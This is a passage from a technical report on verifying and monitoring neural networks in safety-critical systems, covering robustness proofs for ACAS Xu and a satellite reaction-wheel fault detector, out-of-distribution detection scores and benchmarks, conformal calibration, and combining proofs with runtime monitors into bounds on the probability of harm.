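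MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* demonstrates trying a proof before an attack, using a single encounter. Two aircraft 15,000 feet apart are on course to collide, and the network advises a weak right turn. If both speeds can vary by about 3%, linear bounds prove that the advice never changes. At 8%, these bounds are inconclusive, but either splitting the intruder's speed range in two or optimising the slopes of the bounds completes the proof. At 25%, even the optimised bounds are inconclusive, and an attack with random starts finds a counterexample on its eighth attempt.

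In that range the network sometimes switches to "clear of conflict". MathWorks considers this sensible, because the intruder is so slow that the aircraft does not need to turn. The counterexample therefore reveals a fault in the requirement, which specified the same advice over too wide a range of speeds.

Verification tools now run similar chains internally. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries loose bounds, tighter bounds and, where possible, exact analysis. Users can choose when α,β-CROWN runs its adversarial attack, and MathWorks runs it after the first proof attempt for ACAS Xu.

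Sometimes no proof is available. The carmaker Stellantis worked with IRT SystemX on driving models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). According to IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* (2025), Stellantis made significant progress by combining attacks with training, but considers formal verification "still an open question".

### Fault detection in satellite reaction wheels

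A reaction wheel is a disk that turns a satellite when a motor changes the disk's speed. Its bearings wear, and in practice nobody can repair them in orbit. Researchers at the Swedish university KTH developed an algorithm that checks the wheel's spin rate and friction torque for early signs of failure. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 95% on simulated data and a false positive rate below 3%. The algorithm takes around a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to run on board.

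The algorithm distinguishes four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Simple thresholds are enough for A and B. For C and D, it first looks for sudden jumps in dry friction, the part of the friction that does not depend on speed. It fits a linear model to a short moving window of measurements and marks a jump wherever the fit gets worse. It then builds two histograms of jump sizes. The first contains rises followed by roughly equal falls, which are typical of C, and the second contains the remaining jumps, whose pattern indicates D. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, take the histograms as input and return either "no anomaly" or an urgency level.

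Networks this small are easy to verify, and Marabou can settle every question about them, but the data processing is an obstacle to an end-to-end proof. Real disturbances affect the measurements, while the networks read histograms, so the proof would need the set of all histograms that the disturbed measurements can produce. Longuet and Elouazzani, who work at Thales and carried out the study with KTH, know of no tool that can calculate this set. The processing consists of complex mathematics written in Python, and they say no formal analysis tool exists for such code. A tiny disturbance can also create or remove a jump, which changes the histogram abruptly.

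They therefore estimated the set by sampling. They disturbed each series of measurements ten times, computed the ten histograms and recorded the lowest and highest value of each bar. They then used Marabou to check whether every histogram within these limits receives the original class. In one example, with random noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram within the limits that moved a C anomaly from urgency level 1 to level 2.

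The proofs are valid for the networks but not for the whole algorithm, because an eleventh disturbance could produce a histogram outside the limits. For a single bar that varies continuously, the chance that a new random value falls outside the range of the previous ten is 2 in 11, or 18%. A histogram has several bars, so the chance that at least one falls outside its range is at least as high. In the study, the limits changed little after ten repetitions, so the overshoot may usually be small, but nobody has bounded it. As with the pixel ranges for a moving camera, the limits also include inputs that could never occur, and a counterexample may be one of them.

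Domain experts helped to choose the disturbances, which were three kinds of random noise, a slow drift, a change of scale and missing data. The study tested only series that the algorithm had classified correctly and reported the share with a proof:

- **Noise.** At similar noise power, the networks coped best with uniform noise and worst with Poisson noise.
- **Drift and missing data.** Neither made much difference for most classes, although the missing share went up to 50%.
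- **Scale.** A change of more than 2% strongly affected the classification.

Many of these failures concerned only the urgency level. When Longuet and Elouazzani counted only whether the network still detected the anomaly, all the results improved, and the networks proved quite robust to changes of scale. This makes sense if urgency depends on the size of the friction jumps, which scaling changes directly. The remaining errors are more worrying, because they include missed anomalies. Under strong Poisson noise, the network might miss as much as 100% of anomalies, and changes of scale were more likely to hide an anomaly than to cause a false alarm.

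The study also looked for whole sets of histograms that always receive the same class. One useful quantity was the weighted sum, which weights each bar's height in proportion to its position, so larger jumps give a higher sum. The researchers obtained proofs for three of the four classes of the C network. Each proof also requires the bars to stay within limits taken from the data for that class.

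| Proved answer | Weighted sum | Histograms in the data that the sum excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No C anomaly | 0.51 to 1 | 4 (1.3%) |
| C, urgency 1 | 1.32 to 1.83 | 30 (11%) |
| C, urgency 3 | 2.56 to 4.29 | none |

For "no C anomaly", the averages of three and of four neighbouring bars must also stay within limits. The researchers found no such conditions for urgency level 2 or for any class of the D network.

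These results avoid the problem with the data processing. The satellite can compute a histogram as usual and check whether it meets the conditions. If it does, the proof establishes what the network will answer, whatever happened to the measurements beforehand. The proof does not show that the wheel has the fault the network reports, because a disturbance may have turned one fault's histogram into another's.

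### From certified points to a covered domain

A network can be proved stable at 95% of the test points and still be unstable on most of its ODD. Suppose a bearing network is stable only where the vibration and temperature readings differ by less than 0.175. In the training data the two readings usually rise and fall together, so about 95% of test points drawn from the same distribution would pass. But the stable band covers only 32% of the ODD, and the unstable part includes cold bearings that vibrate strongly.

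With many inputs, the proofs cover very little of the domain. If each of Airbus's 216 loads can range from −1 to 1, a disturbance of 5% either way spans at most a twentieth of that range. One proof then covers at most 1/20²¹⁶ of the domain, and a thousand proofs cover at most 10⁻²⁷⁸ of it. Volume is a harsh measure, since most of these load combinations would never occur in flight. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method verifies a finite number of points and does not prove stability over a continuous domain.

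The percentage of provably stable test points can be used to estimate how often the network will be stable in service. If 950 of 1,000 independent test points are provably stable, the network is probably stable at 94 to 96% of the points it will receive, provided they follow the same distribution. Airbus's test points match the training distribution and are meant to represent operation, so 55.8% is a reasonable estimate for the 2-epoch network in service, although it is much less informative about rare conditions.

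Engineers can cover the domain itself by dividing it into boxes and attempting a proof for each one. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides each of one network's five inputs into 12 ranges, which gives 248,832 boxes. Linear bounds proved a constant answer in 35.5% of the boxes in 16 seconds. That answer was "clear of conflict" in every proven box, so the method proved nothing about the turn advisories, where an error could matter most.

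Smaller boxes help when few inputs vary. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh*, only two angles vary, and the program splits only the boxes it has not yet proved. After checking 45,565 boxes, it had covered 99% of this two-dimensional slice. The rest contained the boundaries between advisories. The results also showed a small, isolated region of "strong right" advice, which MathWorks recommends investigating.

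Any classifier with more than one possible answer must switch between answers somewhere, so it cannot be stable for every input if "stable" means that its answer never changes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore relaxes the requirement for inputs close to the decision boundaries, where the answer switches.

Researchers also use "coverage" in a much weaker sense. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divide the ODD of a collision-avoidance system into small cells and exclude impossible or non-critical combinations, which removes roughly 60% of the space. They count a cell as covered once it contains a single test. This works well for finding untested conditions, but they stress that it does not guarantee correct behaviour within the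 cell.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a stricter approach, in which engineers compare the network with a reference at every point of a grid and correct any deviation with a lookup table. This guarantees the correct output for every input on the grid, but it requires a reference and few enough inputs to check them all.

Even a proof of stability for every box would not show that the network's answers are right without a reference to check them against. MathWorks labels each box with the network's own answer at its centre, so a wrong answer that stays the same throughout the box counts as stable. The Airbus requirement also compares each prediction with the network's undisturbed prediction, not with the true stress.

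The satellite study avoids part of this problem by testing only correctly classified series, but its percentages therefore overstate the network's overall performance. The algorithm gave the wrong urgency level to about 20% of the series with a D anomaly of level 2, so even a proof for every series in the test would cover only about 80% of that class. Separate figures for accuracy and stability also don't show how often a classifier is both right and stable. If it is right at 90% of test points and stable at 95%, it could be both at anywhere from 85% to 90% of them, so engineers should count those points directly.

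## How out-of-distribution detection works and what its alarms mean

Suppose the bearing network receives v = 0.1 and t = 0.6, the readings of a bearing that runs hot but hardly vibrates. Both ReLU units are inactive, so the network predicts 1,000 hours of remaining life (y = 10). It meets both requirements at this point, since noise of 0.05 on each reading leaves the estimate unchanged and more vibration never raises it. But hot bearings usually vibrate, and the training data contain almost no readings like these, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should raise an alarm. The vibration sensor may have come loose, in which case the bearing could be about to fail.

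### A score and a threshold

A detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Papers differ on the sign, but here a higher score means a more unusual input. Lowering the threshold catches more out-of-distribution inputs but also flags more inputs from the training distribution.

The simplest detector checks whether each reading is within its usual range, and it would miss the hot, quiet bearing. The vibration is two standard deviations below its mean, but about 5% of ordinary readings are at least that far from the mean. The temperature is only half a standard deviation above its mean. What is unusual is the combination, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account. If the readings are a and b standard deviations from their means and have correlation ρ, its square is:

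M² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With a = −2, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, this gives (4 + 1.8 + 0.25) / 0.19 = 31.8. If the training data follow a normal distribution, a fraction e^(−τ/2) of ordinary readings have an M² above a threshold τ, so a threshold of 9.21 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only about one ordinary reading in 8 million would score 31.8 or more. A bearing with v = t = 2 is farther from the mean in plain distance but has an M² of only 4.2, because strong vibration is not unusual in a hot bearing.

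The detector raises an alarm across more than half of the operational design domain (ODD), although only 1% of ordinary readings fall in that region. A firm needs training data from that region before it can use the network there.

### Scores for larger networks

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar their content is, so most detectors for images use signals inside the network. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The second-to-last layer produces the features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. In the table, L₁, L₂ and so on are the logits and φ(x) is the list of features.

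| Score | Formula | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ, where pₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ) | the logits |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(Lₖ) | the logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value over all classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) | the mean features μ_c of each class and their covariance matrix Σ |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training example | stored features of the training examples |
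| Reconstruction error | ‖x − D(E(x))‖² | a second network that compresses (E) and restores (D) the input |

The first score treats an input as unusual when the classifier gives no class a high probability. It does not depend on the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier outputs logits of 8, 0 and 0 for one input and 2, −6 and −6 for another. It gives the first class a probability of 99.9% in both cases, but the energy scores differ, at about −8 and −2. The second input produced much weaker evidence for every class, which suggests that it may belong to none of them.

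The Mahalanobis score works as in the bearing example, except that it measures the distance to the nearest class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the score depends strongly on the norm of the feature list (its length as a vector), so OOD inputs with small norms can look ordinary. Scaling every feature list to norm one before computing the distance largely removes the problem. The nearest-neighbour score needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but the device has to store many training examples and search them for every input.

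To detect unusual inputs by reconstruction error, engineers train a network to compress ordinary inputs into fewer numbers and then restore them, hoping that it will restore unusual inputs badly. For the bearing, the compressed form could be the average of the two readings. The hot, quiet bearing has an average of 0.35, and restoring both readings as 0.35 gives a squared error of 0.125. Only 1% of ordinary readings have an error above 0.027. But v = t = 1.3 is outside the ODD and has no reconstruction error, so this detector also needs a range check.

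### Monitors of neuron activations

Some monitors record how a network's neurons behave on the training data and raise an alarm when an input makes them behave differently. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes two designs. One stores every pattern of neuron activations seen in training and rejects any input that produces a new pattern. The other, called Outside-the-Box, records the smallest box that contains the training examples' features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside it. Neither design needs a tuned threshold in its basic form.

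Both would miss the hot, quiet bearing. Its reading leaves both units inactive, as do about 11% of ordinary readings. The two outputs are then exactly zero, so no score computed from them can distinguish the bearing from those ordinary readings. The Mahalanobis distance caught it only because it used the raw readings. Large networks rarely lose information this completely, but any detector that uses a network's internal signals is limited to the information the network has kept.

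A few bad training examples can also stretch a box until it accepts almost anything. Guérin and colleagues found that a ResNet-34 image classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that such images often had outlying features. When they fitted the boxes without misclassified images, the monitor caught 77% of the classifier's errors on average, up from 75%. The share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

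### Conformal calibration

The threshold of 9.21 is right only if the readings follow a normal distribution. Conformal calibration sets a threshold for any score without that assumption:

1. Set aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the score.
2. Compute their scores.
3. For a new input, count how many of these scores are at least as high as its own, add 1 and divide by n + 1. Call the result p.
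4. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the engineers are willing to accept.

The method assumes that the calibration inputs and a new ordinary input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With n = 999 and α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when no more than 9 calibration scores are as high as the new one. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, it could never raise an alarm at this α, because p would always be above 1%.

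The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 999 calibration inputs, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points, and with 9,999 by about 0.1.

Exchangeability is easy to violate. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one landing provide far less information than 999 frames from separate landings. A threshold calibrated in summer may produce far more alarms in winter. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many OOD inputs are detected. A random score would satisfy it while flagging only 1% of OOD inputs, the same rate as for ordinary inputs.

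### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

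An engineer choosing a threshold also needs a figure such as the commonly used false-alarm rate at 95% detection. This is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the OOD test inputs.

In papers on OOD detection, FPR@95 is usually the percentage of OOD inputs that the detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. That threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so FPR@95 does not measure it. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts the missed OOD inputs as "false positives" because it treats ordinary inputs as the positive class. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as the positive class but sets the threshold in the same way and also reports the percentage of OOD inputs missed.

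A detector's reported error rate can depend heavily on how its threshold is set. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs score above every ordinary input and the other 10% have the same scores as ordinary inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector misses 9.5% of OOD inputs. To catch 95% of them, it has to flag half of the indistinguishable ones, and therefore half of all ordinary inputs too. This detector has an AUROC of 0.95, but one report could list its miss rate as 9.5% and another its false-alarm rate as 50%.

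### Why most alarms can be false

The probability that a flagged input is actually OOD depends on how often OOD inputs occur, although none of these measures does. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 that are OOD and 19,980 of the 999,000 that are not. There are about 21 false alarms for every true one, so a flagged input has a 4.5% chance of being OOD.

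At one image per second, this detector would raise about 72 false alarms an hour. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without losing any true alarms.

The ratio of 21 to 1 is an average over strong and weak alarms. In the bearing example, suppose again that one reading in 1,000 is OOD, and that OOD readings are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ODD. By Bayes' rule, a reading that just reaches the threshold of 9.21 has about a 1% chance of being OOD. For the hot, quiet bearing, which scored 31.8, the chance is 99.9%. A monitor that passes on the score as well as the alarm therefore lets the rest of the system distinguish strong alarms from weak ones.

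OOD inputs tend to come in runs. If dirt covers the lens, every image after that is unusual, so engineers can set the system to react only after several alarms in a row. This suppresses isolated false alarms but delays the reaction to real problems, and it does little to prevent repeated false alarms from an ordinary scene that triggers the detector for as long as it is in view.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

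Benchmarks separate near OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes, from far OOD inputs, which do not. The table gives results from *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026), averaged over 11 image classifiers that recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The "missed" columns give the share of OOD images that the detector fails to flag at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: missed | Far: AUROC | Far: missed |
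|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.1% | 76.9% | 89.7% | 44.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. It has the best averages here but still misses most near OOD images. If one image in 1,000 were near OOD, VarRatio would raise about 126 false alarms for every true one.

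The results behind these averages vary widely between classifiers. The AUROC of the energy score ranged from 52.5%, barely better than chance, to 90.4%. The ranking of the scores also changes. Energy did worse than softmax probability on average, but on one ResNet-50 classifier in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), it missed 38% of far OOD images while softmax probability missed 51%. The original Mahalanobis score, without the scaling, missed 63%. A firm therefore has to test several detectors on its own network rather than pick one from a published ranking.

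Better classifiers help a great deal with some OOD images and much less with others. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, their most accurate classifier. The best detector for each dataset missed 1.2% of images in a set of plants, 16.9% in NINCO (one of the two near OOD sets behind the table above) and 65% in their own new set.

That set consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's own test data that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. For example, one picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, another kind of fish. People had mistaken these pictures for the known classes, which makes them unusually hard to detect. They may also be closer than pictures of plants to what a factory needs to detect, since a new type of defect can look very much like an old one.

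The lowest miss rate on these pictures, about 51%, came from a different kind of detector. It used SigLIP2, a model that compares images with text, and gave it the names of the 1,000 known classes along with thousands of names of similar things, most of which a large language model had suggested. The detector flagged an image if it matched the extra names too well. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the OOD objects instead, the miss rate fell to 6%, so the model could evidently distinguish these objects when given the right names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes another detector that uses extra names. It also did poorly on near OOD images, missing 61% of NINCO but only 18% of a set of textures.

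Some published results overstate how well a detector works because engineers tuned it on the same kind of OOD data that they tested it on. Lee and Kang measured this effect by fitting a simple detector to ImageNet features. The detector missed 5% of OOD images when the fitting data included other images from the test dataset, and 35% when they left that dataset out entirely. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose from 26% to 80%. The detector had learned to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way.

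A firm that tunes a weld monitor on blurred and badly lit images should run the same check by testing the monitor on something it left out of the tuning, such as oil on the lens or a part from another production line. The published figures can't replace this test because they come from everyday photographs.

### No detector works for every kind of OOD input

Training data contain examples of ordinary inputs but not of everything else that might turn up. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, found that OOD detection is not, in general, learnable from such data. They call it learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm, given enough ordinary data, gets close to the lowest possible error in every one of them.

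Detection can be impossible to learn when ordinary and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose some readings near v = t = 0.5 come from healthy sensors and others from a faulty one that gives plausible values. The best rule for these readings depends on how common the fault is, but the training data look the same however common it is. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that detection can remain impossible even without overlap. It also proves that detection can be learned under stronger conditions, such as when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. It recommends designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting one to work in all of them.

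Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a detector can be learned if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from all possible ordinary inputs. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the training data grow. Assuming only that ordinary and OOD inputs never coincide is not enough, because any finite sample leaves gaps that may contain either kind.

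For the bearing, with τ = 0.1, the ODD can be divided into 15 × 15 = 225 squares. Two readings in the same square are less than 0.1 apart, so a false alarm can occur only in a square without a training example. By a standard bound, about 8,300 training readings keep the average false-alarm rate below 1%, however the ordinary readings are distributed over the ODD. With four inputs, the same calculation gives 160,000 boxes and 5.9 million readings. For images, the number of readings required is impractically large, but the bound covers the worst case, and real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have such helpful properties.

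The theory therefore doesn't rule out useful detectors, but the evidence for one has to include an assumption about the OOD inputs. For example, an engineer can examine the assumption that every fault moves the readings by at least 0.1, but not the claim that the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs.

### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong answer

Guérin and colleagues object that OOD detection looks for unfamiliar inputs, when the danger to people comes from wrong outputs. Networks make errors on familiar inputs and often get unfamiliar ones right. For example, at v = 0.3 and t = 0.2, the bearing network wrongly predicts a longer life as vibration rises, but M² is only 2.9, so the detector raises no alarm. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images until a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all these images as OOD would reject a correct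 answer in four out of five alarms.

To measure how many of a network's errors out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can catch, researchers simulated a perfect detector, using the known labels to flag exactly the OOD inputs. They combined three ordinary image datasets with nine kinds of OOD data each and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. When the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed more when the OOD images were disturbed or attacked versions of ordinary ones. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether the researchers scored them on catching OOD inputs or errors.

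They therefore propose judging monitors by the errors the monitors catch, and call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this definition in studying how to set thresholds, and Dario and colleagues call it an important refinement in their work on runway detection.

The accuracy figures, robustness tests and statistical bounds for a network apply to inputs like those in the tests. An OOD alarm is useful even when the output happens to be right, because it means that this evidence may no longer apply. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call a check on the input distribution an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing a camera system that spots other aircraft. A firm should also measure how many errors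 its monitor catches, but engineers need labelled examples to count errors, and they have none for truly unexpected inputs.

The two targets lead to different decisions about bad weather. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test in which disturbed images of known classes count as ordinary, so a detector loses points if it flags them. This test suits a firm whose network copes well with fog, but if the network has not been tested in fog, the detector should raise an alarm.

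*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third target for monitoring, the features the network has detected in the image. Engineers first establish which internal features the network relies on to estimate position. If those features are missing for a new image, the monitor discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This could catch errors that the other two kinds of monitor miss, if the engineers have identified the right features.

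### Scores that measure something else

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that softmax probability, energy and feature distances do not measure the probability that an image comes from a different source. The first two measure how unsure a classifier is about the class, and the distances measure whether the network's summary of an image is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this mismatch.

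Distance-based detection can fail because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The hot, quiet bearing is an extreme case of the same problem, since its features are identical to those of ordinary readings.

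Detectors that rely on uncertainty can fail because ordinary images can be ambiguous and OOD images can look clear. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these pictures from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, uncertainty scores missed an average of more than 60% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

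They also tested the usual remedies. Combining the two kinds of score did not help consistently, and detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, but it lowered accuracy on disturbed images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "other" class worked only when its training examples resembled the OOD inputs that came later. Measuring the disagreement between several networks is also flawed, because with enough ordinary data the networks come to agree, although OOD inputs still exist.

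A model of the ordinary inputs themselves, such as the normal distribution in the bearing example, avoids the classifier's blind spots. Li and colleagues object to this too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to:

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ordinary)

A model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. Using it alone means assuming that the numerator is the same everywhere, so that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ODD. That assumption may be tolerable for two sensor readings, but it is a poor one for images, because almost every random combination of pixels is noise that no camera would produce.

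This is a strong argument against general-purpose detectors, and the benchmark results support it. It is weaker when engineers know which faults to expect. For example, a loose vibration sensor gives readings near zero at any temperature, so engineers can estimate the numerator for that fault and build a check for it. With such checks in place, the general detector is needed only for faults that nobody has thought of, but it may still miss a large share of them.

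### Fooling the detector

An attacker can use the gradient of a detector's score to find input changes that lower it, just as with a network's output. Starting from the hot, quiet bearing, the attacker raises the vibration reading by 0.12 and lowers the temperature reading by 0.12. That gives v = 0.22 and t = 0.48, where M² is 9.0, just below the threshold. The alarm disappears, and the network still predicts 1,000 hours. Sensor drift could have the same effect.

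A change of 0.12 is large for a sensor reading. Much smaller changes to an image can be enough to mislead a detector that uses the network's features, because the network is sensitive to such changes. An attacker can also target both the network and the detector by searching for an image that produces a wrong output and a low detector score.

Engineers can test for this by including the score in their attacks, and in small cases they can rule it out by proof. For the hot, quiet bearing, noise of up to 0.05 on each reading can lower M² no further than 20.6, still far above the alarm threshold of 9.21, so noise within that limit can't prevent the alarm. For a score based on the features of a large image classifier, the proof has to bound every layer up to those features, so it has the same limits as a proof about the classifier itself.

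## Combining the three: assumptions, monitors and fallbacks

Each of the three methods finds a fault in the bearing network that the other two miss. The table shows this for three readings, with sensor noise of up to 0.06 and an alarm threshold of 9.21 for the squared Mahalanobis distance M².

| Reading | More vibration never raises the estimate | Noise moves the estimate by at most 0.5 | The reading resembles the training data |
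|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.3, t = 0.1 | **fails** | holds (0.12) | holds (M² = 7.4) |
| v = 0.6, t = 0.4 | holds | **fails** (0.54) | holds (M² = 5.0) |
| v = 0.1, t = 0.6 | holds | holds (0) | **fails** (M² = 31.8) |

A firm that used only one of these checks would accept two readings it should not rely on. With all three, it would still have to combine the results into one claim about the whole system.

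### A bound on the probability of harm

Suppose engineers have proved a property for all inputs in a set D, and a monitor checks at run time whether each input is in D. If the fallback is safe, harm can occur in only two ways. Either the input is in D and the network does harm anyway, or the input is outside D and the monitor raises no alarm. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and input in D) + P(input outside D) × P(no alarm | input outside D)

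If one input in 1,000 is outside D and the monitor misses 5% of those, the missed inputs add 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, to the bound.

The proof rules out any harm inside D that would require a violation of the property. Other harm is still possible, since an estimate that never rises with vibration can be 300 hours too high. If engineers ran 60,000 independent tests without a harmful error, the 3/n rule would limit the rate of this remaining harm to 5 in 100,000, bringing the total to 10 in 100,000. But if the harm inside D, the share of inputs outside D and the miss rate are each bounded with 95% confidence, engineers can be only 85% confident that all three bounds hold.

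At one image per second, 5 missed inputs in 100,000 amount to 0.18 per hour. Rail functions with the strictest safety requirements must cause less than one hazard in 100 million hours. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every missed input as harmful. Engineers can tighten it by testing the network on inputs outside D. If only 1% of missed inputs lead to harm, the rate falls to about one harmful input every 550 hours, which is still far too high for such a function.

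The miss rate is the least certain of these figures because it depends on which unusual inputs occur. The best detector score in the ImageNet comparison missed about 60% of near OOD images. At that rate, missed inputs would add 60 in 100,000.

### Why successive inputs are not independent

The bound applies to one input at a time and can be multiplied across a series only if the misses are independent. If the monitor misses 5% of unusual images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a monitor that misses dirt on the lens in one image will probably miss the same dirt a second later, so the chance of missing all three may be close to 5%.

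Risks can also differ greatly at the same average rate. At one image per second, independent misses at a rate of 5 in 100,000 would produce a single bad image every five or six hours, and a system that compares several images before acting could ignore it. If unusual conditions instead last ten minutes at a time and the monitor misses all of one such period in 20, the average is the same, but the misses come as 600 bad images in a row, about once every 3,300 hours. Comparing neighbouring images would not help, because they are all bad. Engineers therefore need to count separate episodes, such as landings or shifts, as well as images.

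### The inputs a detector accepts are not those a proof covers

The bound requires a monitor that checks whether an input is in D, but an OOD detector checks whether it resembles the training data. In the bearing network, more vibration never raises the estimate when the temperature t is at least 1/3, so engineers can prove the vibration requirement on that part of the operational design domain (ODD) and use it as D. About 20% of ordinary readings are colder than that, and the detector flags only 1% of ordinary readings, so it would miss at least 95% of those outside D. It would also raise an alarm at v = 0.1 and t = 0.6, which is inside D.

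The system could check directly whether t is at least 1/3. This takes one comparison and is always correct, but it would trigger the fallback for a fifth of ordinary readings, so repairing the network makes more sense.

The mismatch is worse for images, where the proofs usually cover tiny neighbourhoods around test images. Almost no new image will fall inside one of these neighbourhoods, while an OOD detector accepts many images for which nobody has proved anything. Engineers can still estimate how often such a proof would succeed for images that the detector accepts, if they count only the accepted test images, but this gives no guarantee for any particular new image.

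### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Proofs about a whole vehicle depend on assumptions about where it starts, how it moves and how accurate its sensors are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes deriving monitors from the verified property itself, so that engineers can trace every alarm to the requirement behind it. The engineers then have to decide what the monitor can observe, how much history it needs and how to represent uncertainty.

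Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine several such monitors into a single probability:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and record which combination of them guarantees safety, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it on recorded runs. When a calibrated monitor gives 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
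3. Combine the estimates according to the formula. For "A₁ and A₂", the simplest rule is to multiply them.

If both monitors give a confidence of 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.81. The proof guarantees safety whenever both assumptions hold, so the true probability of safety is at least the probability that both hold. The combined monitor therefore overstates safety by no more than it overstates the probability that the assumptions hold. But small errors in the individual monitors can add up. If each can be wrong by 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.81 guarantees only a 0.58 probability that both assumptions hold.

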